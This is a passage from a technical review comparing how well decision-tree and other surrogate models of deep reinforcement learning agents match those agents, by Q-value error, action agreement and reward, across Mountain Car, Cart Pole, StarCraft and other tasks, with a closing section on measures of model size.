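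CART and M5-RT both have constant leaves and learned from the same history. Their MAEs are nearly equal, at 0.284 for CART and 0.265 for M5-RT, and CART's RMSE is 50% higher. Yet CART reaches the flag in about 157 steps while M5-RT fails to reach it, a difference that the errors alone give no reason to expect.

In Cart Pole, by contrast, the LMUT has both the lowest error and the highest reward among the models trained on the history, and CART comes second on both. The rank correlation between low MAE and high reward, where 1 means identical orderings and 0 means no relation, is 0.89 for the six history-trained models in Cart Pole and 0.03 in Mountain Car. Six models are too few to make much of the exact figures, but Q-value error can clearly be a decent guide to reward in one task and useless in another.

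In Flappy Bird, a state consists of four images of 80 by 80 pixels. M5-MT again had the lowest error, with an MAE of 0.016 and an RMSE of 0.030, and earned 78.26. The LMUT had an MAE of 0.019 and an RMSE of 0.043, the highest RMSE of the four models tested on the history, but it earned the most of the four, 97.62. The DQN earned 123.42. Liu and colleagues also trained an older kind of tree directly on the game, without the network, and it earned 78.51. M5-MT's close match to the network's Q-values therefore gave it no advantage in play over a tree trained without them.

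Liu and colleagues report that the differences in error between the LMUT and the other models are statistically significant. They give no measure of spread for the rewards, so the LMUT's lead of 2.6 steps over CART in Mountain Car may be due to chance, though chance is much less likely to explain the 45-step gap between the LMUT and M5-RT.

### Coverage against optimality

Liu and colleagues attribute these results to a tension between two aims. A mimic model needs to match the network well across a large part of the state space (coverage) and in the states that matter most for performance (which they call optimality). Batch methods fit the whole training history equally, including the agent's early mistakes, so they use some of their limited leaves on situations that a competent agent rarely meets. The LMUT fits recent batches more closely, and these tend to come from a better agent. FIMT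 goes too far in this direction, constantly adapting to its latest input and never building adequate formulas.

They also watched the trees play and saw that the batch trees tended to choose poor actions in a few critical situations, such as when the pole in Cart Pole was tilting quickly to one side.

This explanation is plausible, but the experiment can't isolate it, because the LMUT differs from the batch methods in several ways at once. Only the LMUT and the two versions of FIMT learned from both kinds of data, so they allow a partial check. If bad early play in the history is the problem, switching to live play should improve the reward even if the error doesn't fall. The LMUT's reward did rise in all three tasks, by 4.7 in Mountain Car, 2.1 in Cart Pole and 5.7 in Flappy Bird, even though its MAE also rose slightly each time. For FIMT and FIMT-AF, the error fell in both tasks they could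 run on, but the reward barely changed in Mountain Car and dropped by 2.3 and 8.2 in Cart Pole.

Even where switching to live play helped, the effect was small. On the same Cart Pole history, the LMUT earned 96 more than M5-MT, and switching the LMUT to live play added only 2. This doesn't rule out coverage as an explanation, since the LMUT already gives more weight to recent transitions and may have had little room to improve. The two settings also differ in the amount of data and in the states used for testing, so their errors aren't strictly comparable. Coverage also can't explain why CART succeeded in Mountain Car and M5-RT failed, because both fit the whole history equally.

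The trees also differ in how they handle actions, which may be partly responsible. The LMUT has a separate tree for each action, whereas Liu and colleagues gave CART, and presumably M5, the action as an input alongside the state features. If no split on the path to a constant leaf uses the action, every action gets the same Q-value there and the tree can't choose between them. Q-values in Mountain Car vary far more between states than between actions, so a learner that chooses splits to reduce variance gains little by splitting on the action. CART had more than twice as many leaves as M5-RT, so it would have had more room for splits on the action. This explanation is speculative because the published results don't include a count of ties.

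A simple experiment is still missing, in which M5 and CART are fitted to the same saved record of the trained agent's play and the resulting trees then play themselves. Liu, Sun and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Tree Interpretation from Object Representation for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, came close when they compared CART, M5 and linear model trees on a shared dataset of 50,000 examples. But they judged the trees by regression accuracy and number of leaves, so their results don't show whether the more accurate trees earn more reward.

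*Policy Distillation*, which copied one network into another, gives cleaner evidence for a different cause. For each of four Atari games, it kept the copy's architecture fixed, used data from a trained agent, and changed only the training target. It started the test games from positions that human experts had reached, to prevent the copies from simply memorising sequences of moves.

| Game | Trained on Q-values with squared error | Trained on the best action | Trained on sharpened probabilities |
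|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 33.9% | 77.6% | 94.7% |
| Freeway | 99.4% | 101.4% | 103.5% |
| Pong | 94.4% | 94.9% | 100.9% |
| Q*bert | 122.2% | 147.6% | 155.0% |

The figures are percentages of the original agent's score. The copies trained on Q-values scored lowest in all four games, even though training reduced their squared error. The researchers attribute this to the best action often having only a slightly higher Q-value than the alternatives, a difference that squared error gives little weight. Early bad play can't be the cause, because all the copies learned from a fully trained agent. These copies are neural networks that people can't interpret, but a tree trained to minimise squared error has the same weakness.

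According to *Distilling Deep RL Models Into Interpretable Neuro-Fuzzy Systems*, recent work on distillation gets better results when the training states come from the copy's own play, with some random moves. This may be because the copy's behaviour changes as it learns, which produces more varied states than the original agent's fixed behaviour.

In *ORCAID*, Lopez-Miguel, Eiter and colleagues (2026) widen the data used to train their trees. The trees imitate agents whose actions are continuous quantities, such as how hard to accelerate, so the error is measured in actions instead of Q-values. They group the states the agent visits into clusters, sample evenly from the cluster centres, and add a little random noise. The even sampling stops the most common states from dominating, and the noise adds states just off the agent's usual path, where a tree's small errors are likely to take it.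 They don't sample the whole state space at random because that works badly when a state has many features.

### Two agents with similar scores

Green and Sheppard (2024), in *On the Performance and Robustness of Linear Model U-Trees in Mimic Learning*, changed the agent instead of the tree learner. They used Mountain Car, Cart Pole and Acrobot (which they call Acrobat). In Acrobot, the agent swings a two-jointed chain up to a target height and loses 1 point for every step, up to 500. For each task, they trained a DQN until it met a target score and saved a copy. They then kept training it for at least 1,000 more episodes, until it met the target again, and saved a second copy.

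The two agents for a task therefore score about the same, but one is more robust to noise. To measure robustness, Green and Sheppard added random numbers to each agent's Q-values while it played and widened the range of those numbers until the reward fell below the worst result without noise. The agent with more training withstood more noise in Mountain Car and Acrobot, but less in Cart Pole.

They then trained LMUTs on each agent's live play, with a few changes to the algorithm. The trees performed very poorly when new leaves inherited their parent's formula, as in the original, so each new leaf started from small random weights instead. A leaf that starts this way can't learn a good formula from too few examples, so they also set a minimum number of examples for a split (60 in Mountain Car). They tried two kinds of pruning to limit splits that help too little. Prepruning stops a leaf from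 splitting when its error is already small, and postpruning removes splits after training.

The error in the next table is the median absolute error, so half the tested errors are larger. The reward is a median too.

| Task | Pruning | Less robust agent: error | Reward | Leaves | More robust agent: error | Reward | Leaves |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cart Pole | none | 3.30 | 19.4 | 121.2 | 1.60 | 53.9 | 116.8 |
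| | post | 1.20 | 17.3 | 63.8 | 1.42 | 62.2 | 84.6 |
| | pre | 2.99 | 17.3 | 122.8 | 1.31 | 64.4 | 116.6 |
| | both | 1.13 | 15.2 | 66.0 | 1.34 | 74.9 | 77.0 |
| Mountain Car | none | 140.2 | −200.0 | 196.2 | 497.2 | −155.1 | 194.6 |
| | post | 130.9 | −200.0 | 153.0 | 479.5 | −155.5 | 159.8 |
| | pre | 157.5 | −200.0 | 122.0 | 463.8 | −152.8 | 185.0 |
| | both | 138.4 | −200.0 | 94.0 | 461.9 | −153.5 | 151.2 |
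| Acrobot | none | 25.6 | −306.3 | 88.8 | 21.2 | −352.1 | 89.8 |
| | post | 25.9 | −329.9 | 80.4 | 20.7 | −247.0 | 73.4 |
| | pre | 25.8 | −343.7 | 89.4 | 22.0 | −333.5 | 87.2 |
| | both | 25.3 | −397.4 | 74.6 | 21.6 | −348.3 | 77.0 |

Both Cart Pole agents earn a perfect 500, and random play earns 21.4. Postpruned trees that imitate the less robust agent have a Q-value error of 1.20 and earn 17.3, less than random play. Prepruned trees that imitate the more robust agent have a slightly larger error of 1.31 but earn 64.4. In Mountain Car, the agents score −146.5 and −141.3. A surrogate with an error of 130.9 scores −200, the same as random play, while one with an error of 461.9 scores −153.5.

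Green and Sheppard suggest that the trees reach states where the less robust agent never learned to act well. Its Q-values there would be poor guides even if the tree copied them perfectly. They propose training the agent further on the states the tree visits, then fitting a new tree.

This fits the Cart Pole and Mountain Car results, but each task has only one agent of each kind, so some other difference between the two agents could be responsible. The four rows for each agent are also variations on a single case, so they aren't independent tests. In Acrobot, the more robust agent has a clear advantage only in the two rows with postpruning. Without any pruning, trees that imitate the less robust agent earn 46 more reward.

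Green and Sheppard also measured error and reward on different things. For every combination, they trained five trees and measured the error of the trees' averaged Q-values, but they measured reward by having each tree play separately. Averaging can cancel errors, so an individual tree's Q-values may have a larger error, relative to the agent's, than the one in the table.

Cart Pole results also vary widely between studies that use the same type of tree. Liu and colleagues' LMUT earned 147.91 from live play, 84% of its agent's reward, while Green and Sheppard's best trees earned 74.9, or 15%. The studies differ in the version of the task, the agents and the details of the algorithm. States in Green and Sheppard's three tasks contain only two to six numbers, so a large number of inputs can't explain the poor copies.

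### Errors larger than any possible return

A median error of 461.9 is implausibly large for Mountain Car. With Green and Sheppard's discount factor of 0.99, the worst possible return is −1 / (1 − 0.99) = −100, or about −86.6 with the limit of 200 steps. Every true Q-value therefore lies between −100 and 0, so two of them can't differ by more than 100. All eight Mountain Car errors in the table exceed 100, so in at least half of the tested transitions, the agent's Q-value, the trees' average prediction, or both must have been outside the possible range.

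The noise test suggests that the agents are at least partly to blame. Green and Sheppard give the mean square of the noise each agent could withstand, 1,950 for the less robust Mountain Car agent and 3,926 for the more robust one. For random numbers spread evenly between −a and a, the mean square is a²/3, so the agents withstood noise of roughly ±76 and ±109. True Q-values for different actions in Mountain Car usually differ by very little, because one wrong push wastes only a few steps. Noise of ±76 would be much larger than those differences and make the agent play almost at random. The agent kept its score, so its Q-values for different actions must have been much further apart than the true ones. Either they had become inflated during training, or the training rewards were on a scale that the paper doesn't mention.

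Inflated Q-values are a known problem. *Deep Reinforcement Learning and the Deadly Triad* (2018) describes deep Q-learning experiments in which every true value had to lie between −100 and 100. The estimates never grew without limit, but on many runs they quickly rose to unrealistic sizes and then shrank back to plausible ones.

An agent can play well even when its Q-values are inflated. But if a leaf in the surrogate tree faithfully reproduces one of those values, such as −900, it would badly mislead a reader who took it for an expected return.

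This also weakens comparisons between trees that imitate different agents. If all of an agent's Q-values double, it still chooses the same actions, but a tree that copies it equally well has twice the error. The agent can also withstand noise twice as wide, so it would score as more robust on Green and Sheppard's measure.

One rough correction is to divide each tree's error by the amount of noise its agent could tolerate. In Cart Pole, the agents tolerated noise of about ±0.24 and ±0.44, so the errors of 1.20 and 1.31 become about 5 and 3, respectively. On this scale, the trees that play better also have the smaller error, so the contrast in Cart Pole may be largely an effect of scale. In Mountain Car, the trees that reach the flag still have the larger error after correction, at 4.3 compared with 1.7 for the trees that fail.

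Liu and colleagues had already used a better remedy, relative absolute error, to compare their learning curves across tasks. It divides a model's total error by the total error of always predicting the average Q-value, so it has no units and doesn't change if all the Q-values double. It would have made the two agents' trees comparable, though it wouldn't show whether the errors reverse the order of two actions.

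### What pruning did to error, reward and leaves

Comparing trees that imitate the same agent avoids the problem of scale, and Green and Sheppard's pruning experiments provide several such comparisons.

For prepruning, they set the threshold at the mean square of the noise the agent could withstand, reasoning that smaller errors shouldn't affect its play. Prepruning had little effect on the number of leaves in Cart Pole or Acrobot. In Mountain Car, it cut the leaves from 196 to 122 for the less robust agent and raised the error from 140.2 to 157.5, but the score stayed at −200. For the more robust agent, it removed only ten leaves and lowered the error from 497.2 to 463.8, with no clear change in reward.

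For postpruning, the algorithm keeps the formula that each node had before it split, then runs 30,000 new transitions through the finished tree. If a node's old formula has a smaller total squared error than the leaves below it, the algorithm removes those leaves and the node becomes a leaf again. Postpruning removed between 9% and 47% of the leaves. The error dropped sharply for the less robust Cart Pole agent and changed only modestly elsewhere.

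Postpruning brought the prepruned trees for the less robust Cart Pole agent much closer to the agent's Q-values, but the trees balanced the pole slightly worse. The error fell from 2.99 to 1.13 and the reward from 17.3 to 15.2, and the 95% confidence intervals don't overlap for either measure. For the more robust agent, postpruning raised the reward by 8 to 10 points, while the error fell a little in one case and stayed about the same in the other.

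Acrobot had the widest spread of rewards for a given error. For the less robust agent, the four sets of trees had nearly identical errors, between 25.3 and 25.9, but their rewards ranged from −306.3 to −397.4, and the set with the lowest error earned the least. For the more robust agent, postpruning without prepruning improved the reward from −352.1 to −247.0, while the error fell only from 21.2 to 20.7. With prepruning, postpruning lowered the reward from −333.5 to −348.3.

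Green and Sheppard recommend skipping prepruning and always trying postpruning, then testing the pruned and unpruned trees on new data before choosing one. They think smaller trees are probably easier to interpret, but they don't claim this and propose user surveys to find out.

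## Experiments that compare matching actions with matching reward

Many mimic models output an action and nothing else, so there are no Q-values to compare with the agent's. Researchers then measure action agreement:

```
agreement = (tested states where both choose the same action) / (all tested states)
```

The scale of the agent's Q-values doesn't affect agreement, which avoids the problem in Green and Sheppard's results. But agreement depends heavily on which states are tested.

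### One tree, three agreement scores

Test states can come from a grid, which divides the range of each feature into even steps and includes every combination. They can also come from the agent's play, or from the mimic model's play, with each state labeled with the action the agent would have taken.

Suppose a Mountain Car tree chooses the agent's action in 98% of the states along the agent's usual route to the flag, and in 50% of all other states. These made-up figures give three different scores:

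| Source of the test states | Share on the usual route | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Grid | 20% | 60% |
| Agent's play | 100% | 98% |
| Tree's play | 70% | 84% |

The 98% figure is the relevant one for someone who watches the agent and wants the tree to explain its actions. For someone who plans to use the tree in place of the agent, the 84% figure is more relevant because it covers the states the tree will encounter. The 60% figure gives equal weight to situations that hardly ever arise, though it may interest someone who expects the agent to end up in unfamiliar states.

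An agreement score also needs a baseline. With three actions, random guessing matches the agent a third of the time. If the agent pushes right in 55% of the test states, a one-leaf tree that always pushes right scores 55%.

### Agreement and reward in Mountain Car

In *Designing Interpretable Approximations to Deep Reinforcement Learning with Soft Decision Trees*, Dahlin, Kalagarla and colleagues (2020) tested how well agreement predicts reward. Their Mountain Car agent, a DQN with 1,419 parameters, reached the flag in all 100 test episodes, with an average score of −154.05. They recorded 1,500 episodes and balanced the data so that each action appeared equally often, which left 167,085 examples. They then trained eight hard trees, which use yes-or-no questions, and eight soft trees of Frosst and Hinton's kind, one of each at every depth from 2 to 9.

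They measured agreement on a grid of 100 positions by 100 velocities. To also measure fidelity by what happens when each model acts, they started the agent and the tree from each of 400 states, let both play to the end, and recorded the returns. The value error is the root mean square difference between the two sets of returns, divided by the tree's largest absolute return.

| | Soft trees | Hard trees |
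|---|---|---|
| Value error | Much the same at every depth | Rose slightly with depth |
| Agreement | Highest at depth 5 | Rose with every added level |
| Reward | Closest to the agent's at depth 5 | Matched or slightly beat the agent's from depth 7 |

Agreement identified the best soft tree and correctly favoured the deeper hard trees. Value error failed to identify the best soft tree and, among the hard trees, slightly favoured the shallower ones. One likely reason is that it ignores whether a tree does better or worse than the agent. A tree that reaches the flag ten steps sooner than the agent adds as much error as one that arrives ten steps later, so hard trees that beat the agent would be penalised for doing so.

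Dahlin and colleagues found that about 80% agreement was enough for a reward comparable to the agent's. The best soft tree did this with 190 parameters, 13% of the network's. The hard trees of depth 7, 8 and 9 had 330, 446 and 570. (The first of these counts looks too high. The rule was two parameters per question, and a tree of depth 7 has room for at most 127 questions, or 254 parameters.)

The 80% agreement was measured on a grid of states, and the trees could disagree with the agent in many grid states that neither ever visits. The figure therefore can't be assumed to hold in a test on the agent's own play. It may seem low because even 99% agreement leads to a departure from the agent's path about every hundred steps.

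The pattern was much weaker in Cart Pole, where the agent earned the full 200 in every episode. Agreement and reward barely varied among the hard trees, so these trees provide little evidence for or against the pattern. For the soft trees, Dahlin and colleagues saw no obvious link between reward and either measure of fidelity. They suspect this is because of the grid, which spreads the cart's position over the whole track, out to 2.4 units on each side, while every episode starts within 0.05 units of the centre.

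The grid's velocity range, −0.05 to 0.05, was also too narrow. One push in the standard Cart Pole task changes the cart's velocity by about 0.2, so the first push takes the cart off the grid. A test like this covers many states that a good controller never reaches and misses many that it regularly passes through.

Even with better test states, probably no level of agreement below 100% ensures good play in every task, because a disagreement can lose far more reward in some states and tasks than in others.

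### How VIPER counts the cost of a disagreement

Plain agreement ignores what a disagreement costs. VIPER's state weights, as Bastani and colleagues define them, take it into account:

```
weight(s) = V(s) − min Q(s, a)
```

V(s) is the agent's expected return from state s under its own policy, and the second term is the Q-value of the worst action in that state. If the two actions have Q-values of 150 and 149 in one Cart Pole state, and 150 and 10 in another, the weights are 1 and 140. Before training each tree, VIPER draws a new training set from all the recorded states with probabilities proportional to their weights, so the second state is 140 times as likely to be drawn as the first. An ordinary tree learner then fits a tree to the new set.

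The reward lost by a mistake depends on which wrong action the tree picks, and that isn't known until the tree is built. VIPER weights each state by the largest possible loss. With two actions this makes no difference, since there is only one wrong action. But if a state has Q-values of 150, 149.9 and 10, VIPER gives it a weight of 140 even if the only wrong action the tree would ever pick is the second, which loses just 0.1.

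The weighting rests on an exact relation between disagreement and reward. In every state the tree visits, take V(s) and subtract the agent's Q-value for the action the tree chose. Bastani and colleagues prove that the expected sum of these differences over an episode equals the agent's expected reward minus the tree's. A tree that makes ten mistakes costing 0.5 each and one mistake costing 20 will earn 25 less than its agent. (The values in this result are the true ones under the agent's policy, not the network's estimates of them.)

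They also construct a task where agreement and reward rank two mimic models in opposite orders. In a small version, the agent starts in the middle of a corridor 19 squares long. A side exit eight squares to the left is worth 30 points, the right end is worth 29.5, and the left end is worth nothing. The agent walks left and takes the side exit.

A mimic model that always goes left matches the agent's action in nine of the ten squares it visits, but it goes past the exit and earns a reward of 0. Another that always goes right earns 29.5, although it matches the agent's action in only one of its ten squares, the last, where right is the only possible move.

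VIPER's measure ranks the second model higher, and it is the better choice for anyone who wants to use a mimic model in place of the agent. But it is a terrible explanation, because a reader who relied on it would think the agent was heading right when it was heading left. The model that earns no reward gives the correct direction at every square except the exit.

In Atari Pong, VIPER needed a tree of 769 nodes to earn a perfect score of 21, while DAgger, which counts every disagreement equally, needed 7,967. Bastani and colleagues think VIPER's tree is smaller because VIPER gives more weight to the states where accuracy matters most. They wanted trees that software could verify, so they judged them by reward, size and verification time.

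### The objection that VIPER favours reward over likeness

In *Fidelity-Induced Interpretable Policy Extraction for Reinforcement Learning*, Liu, Chen and Tan (2023) object to using such trees as explanations. (This is not the Liu who developed the LMUT.) They argue that a tree fails to explain a decision when its rules lead to an action the agent did not take. They tested VIPER in the strategy game StarCraft II, where it explained only about 40% of the agent's decisions in a task with two weak units fighting one strong enemy.

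They trace this to VIPER's objective, which they say is designed to increase reward and doesn't explicitly measure similarity to the agent. This is only partly right, because VIPER's loss is a weighted count of disagreements with the agent. In each state, the loss is zero if the tree picks the agent's action and positive otherwise. A tree with enough leaves could bring it to zero by copying the agent wherever the actions differ in value. Matching actions and matching reward conflict when the tree is too small to copy everything. VIPER then sacrifices accuracy in states where the agent barely prefers one action to another, and these may make up most of what an observer sees the agent do.

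Their remedy is to subtract a penalty for unlikeness from the return:

```
adjusted return = return − η × (agent's probability − tree's probability)²
```

The two probabilities are the agent's and the tree's probabilities of taking a given action in a given state, and η (eta) sets how heavily a difference between them is penalized. If the agent takes an action with probability 0.9, the tree takes it with probability 0.4, and η is 10, the penalty is 2.5.

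The penalty doesn't change how a tree grows. In each round, the agent and the current tree share control of the game, and a new tree learns from the enlarged record. The new tree replaces the current one if its adjusted return is higher. The procedure also keeps a ranking of up to ten trees, which it reorders after a small test each round.

Liu, Chen and Tan argue that the penalty does not reduce reward in the long run, because it shrinks to zero as the data grow. This holds only if the tree can copy the agent, and they criticize existing methods partly because a readable model may be unable to do so.

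They compared the methods in battles of three marines against three and eight against eight. They trained each kind of model ten times and tested each trained model over 20 games. The last two rows of the table show the results of their procedure with other kinds of model in place of a tree.

| Model | 3 marines: agreement | 3 marines: games won | 8 marines: agreement | 8 marines: games won |
|---|---|---|---|---|
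| Tree, DAgger | 71.7% | 77.2% | 76.7% | 22.8% |
| Tree, VIPER | 66.0% | 77.8% | 76.5% | 0.7% |
| Tree, with penalty | 89.3% | 87.7% | 79.1% | 24.0% |
| Nearest neighbours, with penalty | 92.3% | 94.4% | 77.4% | 64.3% |
| Support vector machine, with penalty | 90.3% | 86.2% | 76.9% | 78.8% |

The results with three marines support the objection. VIPER's tree won as many games as DAgger's but agreed with the agent less often. The tree trained with the penalty won more games than either and agreed with the agent more often, so closer agreement didn't have to mean fewer wins.

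With eight marines, agreement barely predicts how well a model plays. All five models have agreement between 76.5% and 79.1%, but one wins almost no games and another wins nearly 80%. The model with the highest agreement wins 24%. Perhaps a few decisions determine who wins and the rest are routine. Agreement may also be inflated if the test counted turns for dead marines, which every model would get right because dead marines can't act.

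VIPER's 0.7% win rate is hard to reconcile with the objection. A method that gives up some likeness to gain reward should at least earn more reward, but VIPER's tree agreed with the agent about as often as DAgger's did and won far fewer games. Liu, Chen and Tan suggest that VIPER's sampling discards too many useful examples in a complicated battle.

The Q-values may be another reason. The agent was a team trained with QMIX, which gives each unit its own value function. That function has to rank the unit's actions correctly, but its values needn't equal expected rewards. VIPER weights each state by the gap between V(s) and the worst Q-value. Here that gap may have little to do with how much the choice of action affects reward, which would make the weights close to arbitrary. VIPER was also designed for single agents. *MAVIPER* had already extended it to teams in 2022, but Liu, Chen and Tan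 leave that version out of their comparison, although they cite the paper.

The StarCraft tests show that a procedure with a likeness penalty can find better trees than DAgger or VIPER, at least in the smaller battle. It is unclear how much of the improvement comes from the penalty, because the procedure also differs from VIPER in what controls the game during training and in how the final tree is chosen. The models that played best are also the hardest to read. With a nearest-neighbour model, the explanation for an action is a set of similar states from the model's record, which here held tens of thousands of examples.

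Liu, Chen and Tan also combine the two measures into one by averaging agreement with normalised reward. The average makes methods easy to rank, but it gives a model with 90% agreement and 50% of the reward the same score as a model with 50% agreement and 90% of the reward. Someone who wants to explain the agent would choose the first model, while someone who wants to replace it would choose the second.

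### Fitting a tree to lost value

Sanabria (2026), in *The Shadow Price of Intelligence*, goes further than VIPER by fitting trees to lost value alone. The policy to copy is the computed solution to a planning problem, not a neural network. The problem is to decide which of a provider's language models should answer each class of customer at each hour, given that a customer who gets a poor answer may ask again and add to the queue. The solution is a huge table over times, queue lengths and customer classes, and a three-level tree is much easier to put into practice.

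The fitting minimises what Sanabria calls occupancy-weighted value regret:

```
regret = sum over states of
         (how often the solved policy visits the state)
         × (expected cost of the tree's action − expected cost of the best action)
```

Unlike VIPER's weight, regret measures the value lost by taking the action the tree chooses. A tree that only confuses equally good actions has no regret, however rarely it matches the agent's action.

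Sanabria simulated 24 hours of operation for five cases modelled on commercial providers, with 30 runs of each:

| Case | Cost of the solved policy | Cost of the tree |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | $9.40 million | $9.44 million |
| OpenAI | $1.78 million | $1.78 million |
| DeepSeek | $2.03 million | $2.03 million |
| Kimi | $3.44 million | $3.44 million |
| Google | $9.21 million | $88.87 million |

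The tree nearly matches the solved policy in four cases. Two of these, DeepSeek and Kimi, don't test the tree, because the solved policy takes the same action all day and a tree with one leaf would copy it perfectly.

In the Google case, demand surges at three in the morning. The solved policy switches to faster, weaker models beforehand and so avoids a backlog. The tree costs almost ten times as much. (The size of the gap depends partly on a penalty for delays whose scale Sanabria chose.)

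The weighting is a likely cause. Bastani and colleagues' exact relation between value gaps and reward uses the states that the tree visits, whereas Sanabria's regret uses the states that the solved policy visits. If the tree switches slightly too late, the queue grows to lengths that the solved policy never sees. Those states have zero weight, so what the tree does in them doesn't affect the fitting. DAgger was meant to solve this problem, which remains even with a better measure of how much reward a wrong action loses.

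### The same score from different behaviour

The relation between value gaps and reward also shows why equal reward is weak evidence that a mimic model resembles its agent. Disagreements between equally valuable actions don't affect the total reward, no matter how many there are. Disagreements that lower the reward can also be offset by others where the mimic chose a better action than the agent.

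Cart Pole is an extreme case because every controller that keeps the pole up earns the same full score. Dahlin and colleagues' network, with 38,531 parameters, and their smallest successful hard tree, with six, both earned 200. The scores don't show whether the two would push the cart the same way in any given state. Dahlin and colleagues note that performance alone doesn't indicate how well a tree matches or explains its network.

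Al-Tamari and Kadour (2026) studied a similar task in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Physics-Aware Policy Distillation*, a Master's seminar project. The agent balances a pole by applying a continuous force between −3 and 3, in episodes of up to 1,000 steps. They recorded the agent's play with random noise added to its actions, so that the record would include recoveries from near-falls, and then fitted a tree of depth 7. Besides the usual features, the tree could use the pole's "urgency", its angle plus a multiple of its angular velocity, so that a single split could test how quickly the pole was heading for a fall.

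When actions are continuous, two models almost never choose exactly the same one, so Al-Tamari and Kadour measured the squared difference and the correlation between the forces chosen by the tree and the agent. They monitored both measures during development, but their main criterion was closed-loop success, the share of episodes in which the tree kept the pole up for all 1,000 steps. The tree succeeded in all 50 episodes, and the agent also earned a perfect score of 1,000.

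Their plots show that the agent and the tree with these scores behave very differently. The agent applies small, smooth corrections and holds the pole almost still. The tree can only choose from a fixed set of forces, one per leaf, and it switches rapidly between pushing left and pushing right while the pole swings between two angles. (They report these angles as about ±0.5 radians, which can't be right, because the episode ends at ±0.209.) On a real machine, such switching would wear out the motor. The task's reward doesn't penalise the switching, so comparing rewards doesn't reveal it.

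The tree may still be a fair guide to the agent's general strategy, since Al-Tamari and Kadour report a strong correlation between the two forces on the same recorded states. But a reader who took the tree literally would wrongly expect the agent to jerk the cart back and forth.

A difference in reward is more informative than a match, which can't confirm that the surrogate is an exact copy of the agent. An exact copy would earn the same reward as the agent on average, so a gap too large to be chance shows that the two differ somewhere.

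### Trees that outscore their agents

Sometimes the gap is in the tree's favour. Dahlin and colleagues' deeper hard trees slightly beat their agent in Mountain Car, and some of the network copies in *Policy Distillation* scored well above the original. Ringer and Tokic (2026), in *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning*, report a more striking case. They trained trees with up to 1,024 leaves on the actions of ready-made agents before pruning them. These are some of the scores before pruning:

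| Task | Agent | Tree |
|---|---|---|
| Lunar Lander | 149 ± 34 | 233 ± 58 |
| Lunar Lander, continuous actions | 262 ± 64 | 236 ± 96 |
| Mountain Car | −101 ± 10 | −102 ± 11 |
| HalfCheetah (a running robot) | 8,898 ± 124 | 5,023 ± 356 |
| Walker2D (a walking robot) | 3,917 ± 401 | 1,815 ± 1,061 |

In Lunar Lander, the agent fires a spacecraft's engines to land it on a pad. The tree scored 84 points more than the agent it had learned from, though both scores have wide spreads and their ranges overlap slightly. If the spreads are standard deviations over single episodes, 20 episodes each for the tree and the agent would make chance an unlikely explanation for the difference. Chance is harder to dismiss if the spreads describe variation among a few separately trained models.

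Ringer and Tokic suggest that the agent had overfitted and that the simpler tree generalised better. The tree may also have scored higher because it always takes the same action in a given state. The agent was trained with PPO, a method that produces a probability for each action, and such agents often draw their actions at random from those probabilities. If this agent did so, a tree that copied its most likely action in every state could score higher by avoiding the worse actions the agent sometimes drew.

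If an agent doesn't act at random, Bastani and colleagues' relation implies that a tree can earn more reward than the agent only by choosing better actions in some of the states the tree visits. The tree then lacks some of the agent's faults, which are what a person inspecting the agent most needs to know about. For example, if the lander sometimes hovers above the pad and burns fuel while the tree lands promptly, studying the tree would not reveal the hovering.

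A score of 233 against 149 is a poor match under the strict definition of reward matching. Papers tend to present such results as successes, which makes sense if the tree will replace the agent. *Iterative Bounding MDPs* (2021) makes this distinction between approximating an existing agent with a tree and learning a tree policy directly, and warns that trees perform poorly when they can't approximate their agent well. The two robot tasks seem to fit that description, but the Lunar Lander tree shows that a poor copy doesn't always play badly.

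Whether the Lunar Lander tree explains its agent depends on how often the two choose the same action during the agent's own landings, especially the bad ones. Ringer and Tokic evaluated their trees by reward and number of leaves, which don't measure this agreement. With the agent still available, a researcher could easily check it by replaying the agent's worst episodes, computing the tree's action at every step, and examining the first states where the two differ. Even if the tree described the agent badly, those states would be a good place to start looking for what the agent does wrong.

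## How model size is measured and traded against fidelity and reward

A decision tree with enough leaves can reproduce an agent's action in every recorded state, but it would be too large for a person to read. Researchers therefore report a model's size alongside its fidelity and reward, usually assuming that a smaller model is easier to understand. They measure size in at least six ways. Some reflect how hard it is for a reader to work out one action, and others how hard it is to learn the whole policy.

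### What each measure counts

| Measure | What it counts | Human task it stands for |
|---|---|---|
| Leaves | The endpoints of a tree | Learning every rule, one per leaf |
| Nodes | Tests and leaves together | Reading the whole tree |
| Depth | Tests on the longest path | Working out one action, at worst |
| Parameters | Stored numbers, such as cut-offs and weights | Reading the whole model |
| Bytes | Length of the model written as a program | Reading the whole model |
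| Inference time | Time a computer needs to choose one action | Working out one action |

A balanced decision tree with 1,024 leaves has 1,023 tests, but finding one action takes only 10 of them. At five seconds per test, a person could find one action in 50 seconds but would need almost an hour and a half to read the whole tree. The same tree can therefore look small if a paper reports its depth and large if it reports its number of nodes. Finding actions by hand also becomes slow over a whole episode, since a 200-step Mountain Car episode would take 2,000 tests.

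Depth measures the most tests any state can need, a worst case that may be rare. A tree with 1,024 leaves has a depth of 1,023 if it is one long chain, where each test either ends in a leaf or leads to the next test. But if each test sends half of the remaining states to a leaf, the average state needs about two tests. This average depends on the state distribution, so it can differ between the states the agent visits and those the tree visits when it plays.

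Even the length of the path a state follows through a decision tree can exaggerate how much a person needs to know to explain the prediction. *On Explaining Decision Trees* (Izza, Ignatiev and Marques-Silva, 2020) shows that a path can be arbitrarily longer than the smallest set of feature values that guarantees the prediction. Suppose a tree accelerates only if ten conditions all hold, checks them in order, and brakes at the first failure. If only the tenth condition fails, the path contains ten tests, but the tenth answer alone guarantees braking.

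Long paths also often test the same feature repeatedly. A Mountain Car state has only two features, so any path through an ordinary tree reduces to a range of positions and a range of velocities, however many tests it contains. Cicalese, Laber and Molinaro, in *Decision Trees with Short Explainable Rules*, propose a measure that accounts for this repetition, based on how few features are needed to explain a tree's classifications.

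### When a small count hides a large model

Leaf counts are especially misleading when the leaves contain formulas. The LMUT that Liu and colleagues trained on live play of Flappy Bird has about 229 leaves, fewer than many of their trees for much simpler tasks. But each leaf has a linear formula over 6,400 pixels, so the tree could have up to about 1.47 million weights (229 × 6,400). If the formulas cover all four images in the input, the total is about four times as large.

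To work out one action by hand, a person would have to follow a path through each of two trees, one for flapping and one for doing nothing, and evaluate a formula with at least 6,400 terms at the end of each path. The pixels are black or white, so the multiplications are trivial, but the person might still have to add hundreds of weights. Liu and colleagues didn't expect anyone to do this, and they summarised the tree by marking its most influential pixels on the screen.

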